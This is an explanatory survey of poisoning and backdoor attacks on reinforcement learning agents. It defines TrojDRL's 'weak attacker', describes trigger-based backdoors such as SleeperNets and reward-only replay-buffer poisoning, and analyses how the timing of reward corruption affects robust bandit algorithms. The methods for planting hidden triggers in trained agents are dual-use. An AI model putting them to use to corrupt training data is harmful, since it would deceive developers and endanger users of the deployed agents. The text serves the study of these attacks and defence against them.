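# Weak attackers in reinforcement learning: poisoning observations and rewards without controlling actions

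## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where its data can be falsified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Developers use this method to train game players, robots, self-driving cars, trading programs and large language models. Nobody shows the agent the right action. It learns everything about its task from its training data, so anyone who can falsify that data can change what it learns. Security researchers call this poisoning.

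A weak attacker is a poisoner who can change the observations and rewards that an agent receives in training, but not the actions it takes. The term comes from *TrojDRL* (2019), by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, one of the first studies of hidden backdoors in agents built on neural networks. How much this restriction limits the attacker depends on what the agent does with its data, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

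### The loop

In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto reduce reinforcement learning to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is always a single number, and a new state. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it.

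Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state, which is the actual condition of the environment, from the observation, which is what the agent receives. The observation may be partial or noisy. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only the corridor ahead. A poisoning attacker can alter the observation without changing the state. For example, adding a grey square to the corner of an image from a car's camera does not move the car.

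When the observation reveals the full state, the standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one.

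Sutton and Barto place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even when both are in the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it. The agent therefore has no second source against which to check a reward. States and rewards can also come from different sources. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo take in actions and return states, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. Someone who controls the simulator may therefore be unable to change the reward.

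### From rewards to behaviour

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, the return is

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the soda-can robot finds a can (+1), then finds nothing (0), then runs out of battery (−3), and that γ is 0.9. The return is −3 from the last step, 0 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 from the middle step, and 1 + 0.9 × (−2.7) = −1.43 from the first. The first search therefore looks like a mistake, even though it found a can. If γ is 0.5 instead, the return from the first step is 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0.25, and the search looks worthwhile.

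An attacker who changes only the last reward, from −3 to +3, raises the return from the first step to 3.43 and changes the returns credited to all three actions. But future rewards can also weaken the attack. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a single false bonus can be small compared with what a far-sighted agent already expects to earn.

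Three further quantities turn returns into lessons. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If searching has an action value of 4 and waiting has 2, and the robot does each half the time, then the state's value V is 3. The advantage is therefore +1 for searching and −1 for waiting.

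Policy-gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms, use the advantage directly. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, J(θ) is the return that the network can expect, and the algorithm moves θ in the direction that raises J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here E is an average over the agent's experience and α is the step size. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable in state s. The advantage multiplies this term, so the update moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

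In the robot example, suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of searching to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 means 50%. At θ = 0, ∇log π is 0.5 for searching and −0.5 for waiting. The average over the two actions is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5. A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of searching to 62%.

If an attacker inflates the rewards that follow waiting so that its action value appears to be 6 instead of 2, V becomes 5, the advantages swap signs, and the same step lowers the probability of searching to 38%. The attacker does this without controlling any actions. If they instead add 4 to the value of both actions, V also rises by 4, the advantages don't change, and the robot learns what it would have learned without the attack. False rewards only work if they change the value of one action relative to the others, so the attacker needs the agent to try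 more than one action.

A real agent does not know its advantages and has to estimate them. Actor-critic algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict V, and one common estimate of the advantage is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). A false reward enters this sum at full size. It also enters the training of the critic, which over time shifts V itself. A false observation does something different: it decides for which input the network learns the lesson. If the attacker adds a grey square to the image and then falsifies the reward, the network adjusts its behaviour for images with grey squares. (Neural networks generalise, so some of the adjustment may leak into its behaviour elsewhere.)

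Q-learning, the main alternative, learns action values and picks the action with the highest value. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This rule also uses the reward at full size.

### Fresh and stored experience

Each step produces a transition, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Algorithms differ in what they do with this record.

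On-policy methods learn only from fresh episodes. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, the algorithm updates the policy from those transitions, and the next round uses new ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, works this way. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, including older versions of the agent, so they can keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the algorithm draws random batches. The deep Q-network (DQN), known for learning Atari games from the screen image, uses a replay buffer. Murphy's reasons for using one are that the algorithm can use each transition many times and that a random batch avoids the near-duplicates that come from adjacent moments of play.

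A falsified transition in a fresh batch affects one round of learning, whereas one in a replay buffer can be reused in many batches until the algorithm discards it. In both cases, someone with access to the training machine could edit an episode's data after the episode ends and before the update. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) use this opportunity to attack PPO in *SleeperNets*. They note that an attacker would need to do even less in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training, because altering the dataset would be enough.

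### Poisoning, test-time attacks and the two goals of a poisoner

Test-time attacks differ from poisoning in that they begin after the agent has finished learning. The attacker makes small, often imperceptible changes to the agent's inputs that cause it to choose bad actions. These attacks exploit weaknesses that remain after untampered training, so the attacker needs no access to the training. The network's parameters do not change, and the agent behaves normally again when the altered inputs stop. Poisoning changes the parameters themselves, so the damage can persist after the agent is deployed, even if the attacker has already left.

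Poisoners pursue one of two goals. Some want the agent to learn a target policy, which sets the attacker's chosen behaviour in every state. Rathbun and colleagues call this policy replacement in the SleeperNets study. It involves no secret signal, so the agent follows the target policy all the time once it has learned it, including while its developer is testing it. The attacker may accept this if the target policy looks plausible or the testing isn't thorough.

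The other goal is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the observation. The attacker wants the agent to take a chosen target action whenever it sees the trigger, whatever the consequences, and to do its job properly otherwise. Kiourti and colleagues used a grey square, three pixels by three, in the corner of an Atari screen. In the SleeperNets experiments, the trigger for a simulated car was a distance-sensor reading that showed four vases around the car in a world with only one, and the target action was to accelerate. The attacker chose an impossible reading deliberately, because if triggered observations never occur naturally, what the agent learns about them need not conflict with what it learns about the ordinary task, and the developer will not set off the backdoor by accident.

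A backdoor therefore combines the two kinds of attack. The attacker plants it during training and uses it afterwards, which requires some way to show the trigger to the trained agent.

### Three measures

Researchers judge a backdoor attack by three numbers. One is the attack success rate, which is how often the trained agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. It is the average over states of π⁺(a⁺|δ(s)), where δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the target action and π⁺ is the poisoned policy. *SleeperNets* measured it by running an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation, and calculating the probability that the agent would choose the target action. Continuous actions need a different definition, because a steering angle will never match its target exactly. In the simulator study, Rathbun and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the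 target action. On a physical robot, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) counts the share of trials in which the robot carries out the target behaviour after the trigger appears in its observations.

An attack's success rate is meaningful only relative to a baseline, because an agent that picks at random among four actions takes the target action a quarter of the time even without a backdoor.

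Benign return is the total reward the trained agent earns when no trigger is present. Researchers often divide it by the return of an unpoisoned agent, so that 100% means no visible loss. The attacker wants benign return to be high because training software reports the return to the developer as learning proceeds. A developer whose agent plays badly will look for the cause, or discard the agent along with its backdoor and train another.

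Neither figure means much without the other. On a highway-merging task, Rathbun and colleagues tested a version of an earlier attack, BadRL, and found a benign return of 100% with a success rate of 0.2%. The attack had in effect produced a healthy agent. On a car-racing task, a version of TrojDRL without control of actions reached a success rate of 73.0%, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its normal return, and few developers would put such a driver into service. (These are averages over three training runs, and the car-racing results varied a great deal from run to run.)

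The third number, the poisoning rate, is the share of training steps the attacker alters. The attacker wants it low because fewer alterations are harder to detect in the data and leave more of the training intact, which protects the benign return. Kiourti and colleagues planted targeted backdoors in agents trained on five Atari games by poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger appeared. Poisoning more states, up to about 1% of the total, could reduce the agent's performance in clean play. Limits in later experiments vary widely. *Angel or Demon* (2026) caps every attack at 0.4%, while the robot experiments in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* allow 5%.

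The poisoning rate is the share of steps an attacker alters, regardless of the size of each change. An attacker who changes one reward in ten thousand from 1 to 1,000 therefore gets a lower, better rate than one who changes ten in ten thousand from 1 to 2, even though a developer who plots the rewards would spot the first attacker immediately.

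## What a weak attacker may and may not change

In the TrojDRL study, Kiourti and colleagues define two attackers by what each can alter in the traffic between the agent and its environment.

| | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | can change | can change | can change |
| Weak attacker | can change | cannot change | can change |

Kiourti and colleagues write "state" in their table where this one has "observation", but they mean the state as the agent sees it. The permissions are the same whether the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action (a targeted attack) or just to play badly (an untargeted one). The untargeted weak attacker appears only in the table. Their only untargeted procedure replaces the agent's action with a random one, which a weak attacker cannot do, so all their evidence about weak attackers comes from targeted attacks.

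Neither attacker can change the networks' architecture or the learning algorithm, or write directly to the networks' parameters. The agent has to learn the behavior they want through training. Without these limits there would be little to study, since an attacker who could rewrite the algorithm could program the backdoor directly.

The list covers only what a weak attacker may and may not change. The attacker must also be able to see the agent's actions, because the false reward depends on whether the agent took the target action. The list doesn't limit how many steps the attacker alters or how large a false reward can be. Kiourti and colleagues limit both for stealth. Their attacker poisons few states and keeps false rewards within the normal range, which is −1 to 1 in their games.

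### Permission and knowledge

Kiourti and colleagues published this table in the 2019 preprint and again in a 2020 conference paper, but they described the weak attacker differently each time. In the preprint, a client trains an agent in an environment that somebody else has tampered with or built as a trap. In the conference paper, they add that the weak attacker works "in a black-box setting with only access to the environment". The strong attacker is white-box, with access to the agent's model as well.

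"Black-box" and "white-box" describe what an attacker knows, whereas the table describes what an attacker can change. The two don't go together even in TrojDRL, although the conference wording can suggest that they do. Both the strong and the weak attack poison the data at regular intervals fixed in advance, and neither uses the network's parameters. The only difference is that the strong attack also replaces the action.

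Other researchers have mixed permission and knowledge freely. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can change only the reward, and only by a limited amount, but who knows the environment's transition probabilities and can read the agent's whole table of action values at every step. This attacker has less permission than a weak attacker and far more knowledge than a black-box one. The knowledge is worth having. By fitting each false reward to the current table, the attacker can impose a target policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, where an attacker who ignores the table needs exponentially many. (The fast attack does require larger false rewards and a target policy that covers only a few states.)

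*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives its attacker the same permission but no knowledge of the environment or the agents' learning algorithms. The attack still needs not much more poisoning than the best white-box attack. The same holds for attackers who can change only actions. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) design a white-box attack for an attacker who knows the whole MDP and a black-box attack for one who knows neither the MDP nor the agent's algorithm. The black-box attack nearly matches the white-box one.

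BadRL, by contrast, can run with the weak attacker's permissions, but Rathbun and colleagues point out in the SleeperNets study that BadRL's attacker needs full access to the developer's task to train a network that finds the states where the target action does the most harm. A developer with a proprietary task is unlikely to grant that access.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) specifies the attacker's "poison aim" (states, actions or rewards) separately from whether the attacker knows the agent's algorithm and policy. Even the paper's white-box attacker doesn't know the environment, while Liu and Lai's white-box attacker may know little besides the environment. Because "white-box" has such different meanings, it is a poor addition to the definition of "weak attacker", which is clearer if it refers only to what the attacker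 may change.

### Chosen, executed and recorded actions

The "action" column of the table needs more care than the other two because an attacker can make three actions differ at each step: the chosen action, which the agent's policy selects; the executed action, which the environment carries out; and the recorded action, which enters the training data. Without an attack they are always identical, so one symbol can stand for all three.

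*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to tamper with actions. The agent chooses a, and the attacker replaces it with a° before it reaches the environment. The environment draws the next state from P(·|s, a°) and returns the reward r(s, a°). The agent doesn't know about the swap and attributes both to a, so the recorded action is still the agent's choice and only the executed action is different. The strong attacker in TrojDRL overwrites the agent's choice itself, so the environment executes the replacement and the agent learns from it as though it had chosen it. The executed and recorded actions match, but neither is what the agent chose. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), the attacker leaves the executed action alone and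 changes the stored copy after the episode ends.

One step in the training of a driving agent shows that the differences matter a good deal. Suppose the car is on a straight road and the agent can go forward or turn right. Every step on the road earns a reward of 1. Turning right takes the car off the road, earns −1 and ends the episode. The agent chooses forward, the attacker's target action is to turn right, and γ is 0.9. If the car keeps driving safely forever, the unpoisoned return for this step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In every attack below except the swap, the attacker also adds a trigger to the observation.

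| | Chosen | Executed | Recorded | Reward in the data | Return credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | forward | forward | forward | 1 | 10 to forward |
| Weak attacker | forward | forward | forward | −1 (false) | 8 to forward |
| Strong attacker in TrojDRL | forward | right | right | 1 (false) | 1 to right |
| Action swapped in transit | forward | right | forward | −1 (real) | −1 to forward |
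| Stored action edited later | forward | forward | right | 1 (real) | 10 to right |

The weak attacker makes going forward look slightly worse, but the car stays on the road, and all the good rewards that follow still count in favour of going forward. An attacker who swaps the action in transit changes what happens next. The car leaves the road, which makes going forward look much worse even though no reward was altered. An attacker who edits the stored action changes which action gets the credit, so the right turn is credited with a long stretch of safe driving it didn't cause.

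The weak attacker can change neither the executed action nor the recorded one, because Kiourti and colleagues represent both with a single variable that this attacker cannot change. Neither of their attackers can set the chosen action directly, since that would mean altering the policy itself. But both can influence it, at the moment of choice through what the agent observes and over time through what it learns.

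A looser rule would require the environment to carry out whatever the agent chose but let the attacker edit the record afterwards. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "not controlling the agent's actions", and the two rules are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues, for example, call the actions in their data executed actions, but their attacker changes them after the agent has finished acting and before it learns, so they are recorded actions. Yet in one of their examples, an attacker inserts a fake item into a recommender system's list. If a user sees that item, the attacker has changed the executed action too.

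### Borderline cases

An attacker who edits only rewards satisfies both the permission list and the looser rule. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) plant backdoors this way in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, changing only the rewards in a replay buffer. Because they cannot add a trigger to the training observations, they use states that occur naturally but rarely. When the agent's task is to balance a pole on a cart, the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of centre. For a one-legged hopping robot, it is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. Once the agent is in use, the attacker activates the trigger by setting the cart's position or falsifying the angle reading. With the backdoor, the hopping robot lost 2% of its normal performance when the trigger was absent and up to 82% when it was present; for a two-legged walker, the figures were 5% and 71%.

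This attacker uses only one of the weak attacker's two permissions but still counts as weak, because the list sets a maximum. The attacker also works inside the developer's training machine, where the replay buffer is, while both versions of TrojDRL place the weak attacker in the environment. The permission list therefore also leaves the attacker's location open. Location is important to a developer deciding what to guard, but it does not affect what the agent learns from a given set of changes.

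Stored datasets are harder to classify. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) poisons up to 5% of the transitions in a fixed dataset from which simulated robots learn to run, walk and hop. As a trigger, the attack sets one feature of the state to its 95th percentile, which is unusual but valid. It picks a feature that normally varies with others and leaves those others unchanged, so each reading looks ordinary and only the combination is odd. It then replaces the recorded action with a harmful one and attaches a high reward. The harmful action has to resemble the original because the offline algorithms under attack avoid actions unlike those in the data. The attack therefore starts from the real action and moves it in small steps towards lower estimated value.

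Zhao and colleagues call this a black-box attack, and it is one in the sense that the attacker cannot interfere with the training, the algorithm or the environment. It is not a weak attack under the permission list, because it changes actions. It satisfies the looser rule, but only trivially, because the robots in the dataset made their movements before the attacker arrived, and nobody can override a finished action. The agent under attack chooses no actions during training, so the recorded action is the only one of the three that an attacker can change. Anyone who poisons a stored dataset therefore satisfies the looser rule, however freely they rewrite the data. The permission list is still useful here because it separates attackers who alter the actions in the dataset from those who leave them alone.

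The owner of a malicious simulator can break both rules. In the simulator study by Rathbun and colleagues, the simulator replaces the agent's action with a random one when the agent sees the trigger but doesn't choose the target action. Their attacker cannot read or change the rewards. The conference version of TrojDRL gives hacking the simulator as its example of a weak attack, but anyone who has hacked a simulator can disregard the actions it receives. The hacker stays within the weak attacker's limits only by choosing to carry out every action faithfully, and has the weak attacker's full powers only if the simulator also supplies the rewards. "Access to the environment alone" and "no control of actions" are therefore different restrictions.

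Executing each action faithfully would not be enough to keep the attacker weak. A simulator could accept "forward" and then make the road so icy that the car slides off to the right. Rangi and colleagues treat control of the environment's transitions as strictly more powerful than control of actions, because it can produce outcomes that no available action would. This is a good reason to prefer the permission list to the looser rule, which, taken literally, would allow the attacker to ice the road. Under the list, the attacker may falsify the agent's view of the next state but may not change which state comes next.

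*Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attacker who supplies one of the other agents in a shared training environment and poisons the data through that agent's legitimate moves. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's return by 80%. The attacker falsifies no observation, reward or action, and so would count as weak under the list above or any other test based on what an attacker may overwrite. But the attacker's agent can change what happens next, for example by pulling its car out in front of the victim's, which a weak attacker cannot do by falsifying a reading.

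### A partial order

One attacker is at least as strong as another if they can make every change the other can. Permissions therefore give only a partial order of these attackers, since some pairs can't be ranked this way.

| | Observation | Reward | Executed action | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward editor | no | yes | no | no |
| Weak attacker | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strong attacker in TrojDRL | yes | yes | yes | yes, but always matches the executed action |
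| Dataset editor | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Action swapper | no | no | yes | no |
| Simulator owner without access to rewards | yes | no | yes | no |

The reward editor is less powerful than the weak attacker, who is less powerful than both the strong attacker and the dataset editor. The last two can't be ranked against each other, because only the strong attacker can send the car off the road and only the dataset editor can credit a right turn with the rewards of driving straight.

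The weak attacker also ranks neither above nor below the action swapper or the simulator owner, since each of them can alter the executed action but not the reward. Claims that one attacker is "more restricted" than another therefore need checking. Liu and Lai say this of their action swapper in comparison with attackers who poison the environment or observations (in which they include rewards). The claim holds against an attacker who controls the environment's transitions. Compared with a weak attacker, the action swapper has less precise control, because it changes observations only indirectly and, with four possible actions, has only three alternatives to choose from, whereas a false reward can be any number. But it can change the executed action, which a weak attacker cannot. Rathbun and colleagues similarly describe their malicious simulator as more restrained than earlier attacks. It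 is more restrained with respect to rewards and access to the developer's machine, but it depends on overriding executed actions, which their own earlier SleeperNets attack never did.

Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who controls only rewards must fail on some tasks, and so must one who controls only actions. An attacker who controls both can always succeed.

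All these comparisons assume that the attacker uses each permission within limits. A weak attacker who could falsify every observation and reward, and who had a good model of how cars behave, could show the agent a fictional crash and its penalty while the real car stayed on the road. The agent learns only from its data, so it would learn exactly what it would have learned from a real crash, and the attacker would have the benefit of controlling its actions without the permission to do so. Actual weak attackers usually work under much tighter limits, adding a small trigger to a small share of the training steps. The tighter those limits, the more the attacker loses by having no control over actions.

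## Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

In research on bandits, "weak" and "strong" describe when an attacker has to decide, rather than what they may change. A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem in which the situation never changes. On each round the agent, or learner, picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward. Its pick has no effect on later rounds. For example, a website faces a bandit problem when it picks one of several adverts for each visitor and earns money if the visitor clicks.

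In the bandit literature, a weak attacker commits to the false rewards before the learner picks an arm, while a strong attacker sees the pick first. Both can only falsify rewards, not change the pick, so the TrojDRL permission list would class both as weak. "Early attacker" and "late attacker" are less confusing names. Bandit researchers don't fully agree on the old names either. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the early attacker "medium" and uses "weak" for one who doesn't respond to the learner at all.

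### Why it pays to wait

The early attacker comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, who had click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Each round t has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws a true reward rₜ(i) for every arm i.
3. The attacker, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, sets a false reward r̃ₜ(i) for every arm.
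4. The learner draws an arm Iₜ and receives r̃ₜ(Iₜ).

The attacker pays for the largest change to any arm, whether or not the learner picks that arm:

C_early = Σₜ maxᵢ |r̃ₜ(i) − rₜ(i)|

A late attacker acts after the draw. They see Iₜ and its true reward, change that one number, and pay only for that change:

C_late = Σₜ |r̃ₜ(Iₜ) − rₜ(Iₜ)|

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.8 and arm B always gives 0.5, and the attacker wants A to look worse than B. The learner currently picks A 10% of the time, or about 100 times in 1,000 rounds. Subtracting 0.5 from A's reward makes it appear to be 0.3.

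| | Rounds altered | Budget spent | A's average reward, as the learner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late attacker | 100 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Early attacker, same effect | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Early attacker, same budget | 100 | 50 | 0.75 |

The early attacker with a budget of 50 can falsify A's reward in 100 rounds, and the learner picks A in about 10 of those. The other 90 picks of A return the true reward of 0.8, so A still looks much better than B. In general, if the learner picks A with probability p, an attacker that waits needs only a fraction p of the early attacker's budget. This fraction shrinks as the attack succeeds, because the learner picks A less often as its estimate of A falls.

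Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference can also be seen as one of how corruption is counted. Before the learner's action is drawn, early and late attackers can both write down the same plan, such as "if A, take off 0.5; if B, do nothing". This plan adds 0.5 to the early attacker's corruption total in every round, but adds 0.5 to the late attacker's total only when the learner picks A.

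An attacker gains nothing by waiting to see the learner's pick if that pick is predictable. Some algorithms have no randomness, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and its data can work out the next pick and falsify only that arm's reward. Randomness is therefore the learner's main protection against an attacker who must act before the pick, but it doesn't help if the attacker can act after seeing it.

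### What timing does to the guarantees

Researchers measure the damage by regret, the reward a learner loses by not always picking the best arm:

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(Iₜ))

Here T is the number of rounds, μ(i) is the true mean reward of arm i, and μ* is the highest of these means. In the example, picking B 900 times costs 900 × 0.3 = 270. Without an attack, a good algorithm's regret grows only like log T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, means the learner goes on losing about as much per round as it did at the start. (Lykouris and colleagues calculate regret from the falsified rewards instead, but Wang and colleagues note that this changes it by at most twice the attacker's budget.)

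Standard algorithms are fragile because they decide quickly. Active arm elimination, for example, permanently drops an arm after a run of poor results, so an attacker who falsifies roughly the first log T rounds can get the best arm dropped. To counter this, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, some fast and some slow, and choose at random which copy acts. A slow copy that acts with probability p receives, on average, a share p of the corruption, and it can override the faster copies. The learner doesn't need to know the attacker's budget C. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is KC × Σ 1/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm's mean and arm i's.

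*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the multiplication with an addition, giving a bound of KC + Σ 1/Δᵢ. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, this lowers the bound from about 90,000 to about 1,090, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm never drops an arm permanently, and it bases each phase only on data from the previous one, so the influence of old corruptions fades.

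Late attackers do far more damage. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack called ACE that makes a learner favour a target arm chosen by the attacker. Whenever the learner picks a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward by an estimate of how much better that arm is than the target, plus a safety margin for errors in the estimate. The rewards the learner sees are then consistent with the target arm being best. A good learner tries arms that look inferior only about log T times, so the attacker has to alter only about log T rewards to make the learner's regret linear. The attacker needs to alter fewer rewards when the learner is better at avoiding bad arms.

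Liu and Shroff tested ACE on three common algorithms in a two-armed bandit over 100,000 rounds. The algorithms picked the worse arm in most rounds, and the attack costs grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Liu and Shroff write that the change in timing "leads to opposite results" from those of Lykouris and colleagues.

ACE needs only a small budget against learners that explore very little, and a learner can protect itself by exploring more. A learner that knows the attacker's budget is at most C also knows that an arm's average reward after N picks is off by at most C/N. Wang and colleagues analyse an algorithm that adds C/N to its margin of error and drops an arm only when corruption of that size couldn't explain its low average. This keeps regret to about Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + KC, even against a late attacker. The extra exploration adds regret whether or not anyone attacks.

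Wang and colleagues also prove that the KC term is unavoidable, and their proof shows why waiting helps the attacker. Suppose one arm gives a small reward ε and all the others give nothing. A late attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks the good arm, which hides it for C/ε picks. The learner can't tell which arm is good, so it must try each one about that many times. This takes on the order of KC/ε rounds, and the learner loses ε in most of them, or about KC in total. An early attacker has to erase the good arm's reward in every round, so the budget runs out after C/ε rounds, when the learner has lost at most C.

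| Setting | Regret with an early attacker | Regret with a late attacker |
|---|---|---|
| K separate arms, learner knows the budget | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + C | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + KC |
| K separate arms, learner doesn't know it | Σ (log² T)/Δᵢ + C | √(KT) + KC² |
| Linear bandit, fixed rewards | d√T + √d·C | d√T + dC |
| Linear bandit, changing rewards | d√T + √d·C | d√T + dC |

(The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, and C is the budget under each attacker's own accounting.)

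When the learner doesn't know the budget, the C² term means that a late attacker needs a budget of only about √T to cause linear regret, while an early attacker needs about T. Over a million rounds, those budgets are roughly a thousand and a million. Wang and colleagues' figure of √T applies to their own algorithm, and they don't rule out others that resist attacks better but have more regret when there is no attack.

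The last two rows concern linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each arm and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. A false reward for one arm then also misleads the learner about similar arms. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) show in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that some linear bandits nevertheless cannot be attacked with a small budget. For fixed rewards, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that the best possible guarantees contain a term √d·C for an early attacker and dC for a late one. With d = 100, the late attacker's term is ten times as large for the same budget C. The same paper proves that any algorithm without randomness has the dC term even against an early attacker, so the learner has to randomise to get the better guarantee.

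They left open the case where the weights change from round to round and the attacker moves late. Their bound there was √(d³T) + dC, and nobody knew whether the first term could be as small as it is without corruption. In October 2026, Di and Gu proved in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that it can be, with the bound d√T + dC shown in the table.

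The difficulty was that such learners divide each reward by the probability of the pick, to make up for picking some arms rarely. If the learner picks A 10% of the time, a false reward of 0.5 counts as 5. Against an early attacker this averages out, because nine times in ten the learner doesn't pick A and the false reward has no effect. A late attacker can save the whole budget for the rare picks. Di and Gu replace these probabilities with a weighting that limits how far one false reward can move the estimates. Their learner must know the budget. For a continuous range of actions, the method also has to consider a number of actions that grows exponentially with d, so there is still no efficient version for that case.

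An attacker that acts only early can still do great harm to a learner that isn't built to resist attacks. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes an attacker that never sees which arm the learner picks. The attacker first sets every arm's reward to 0, then sets the target arm's to 1 and the others' to 0, and then stops. In one experiment, the better arm had a mean reward of 0.9 and the target 0.8, and the attacker falsified rewards in only the first 100 of 50,000 rounds. The learner used UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest optimistic reward estimate, and almost never picked the better arm after the attack.

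By the end of the attack, the learner has tried the better arm about 17 times and received no reward. UCB's optimistic estimate for that arm is then 0 + √(ln 50,000 / 17), or about 0.80, which is no higher than the target's true mean, so the learner has almost no reason to try the arm again and discover its true value. The attack works on algorithms that rely on each arm's average reward and number of picks, but it fails against EXP3, a randomised algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary sets.

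Which attacker a developer should expect depends on the application. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, consider the late attacker more realistic, since a malicious user of a recommender system sees the recommendation before responding to it. The bot in Lykouris and colleagues' own example also acts late, since it searches until a rival's advert appears and then doesn't click. A defence against late attackers also works against early ones, because the same changes to the rewards never add up to more under the late attacker's budget than under the early attacker's.

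### TrojDRL's weak attacker moves late

Kiourti and colleagues' attacker is weak because it cannot control the agent's actions, but its timing is strong because it sees the agent's action before setting the false reward. That reward is +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

Waiting gives them little advantage, however, because they falsify the reward at every poisoned step, whatever the agent does. An early attacker who could attach a separate false reward to each possible action would get the same result. A single false reward fixed in advance for all actions would not work, because it would not favour the target action.

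### Knowledge and budget

An attacker's knowledge is separate from its timing. An attacker may know the algorithm, every arm's mean and the learner's current probabilities, and still not know which arm the learner will draw. ACE's attacker, by contrast, sees every pick but knows neither the algorithm nor the means. It estimates the means from the true rewards as training proceeds.

Not knowing the learner's algorithm makes the attack less efficient. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, had already designed late attacks tailored to two particular algorithms. In Liu and Shroff's experiments, ACE had to change the rewards slightly more in total than the tailored attack did against one of these algorithms, and much more against the other, UCB.

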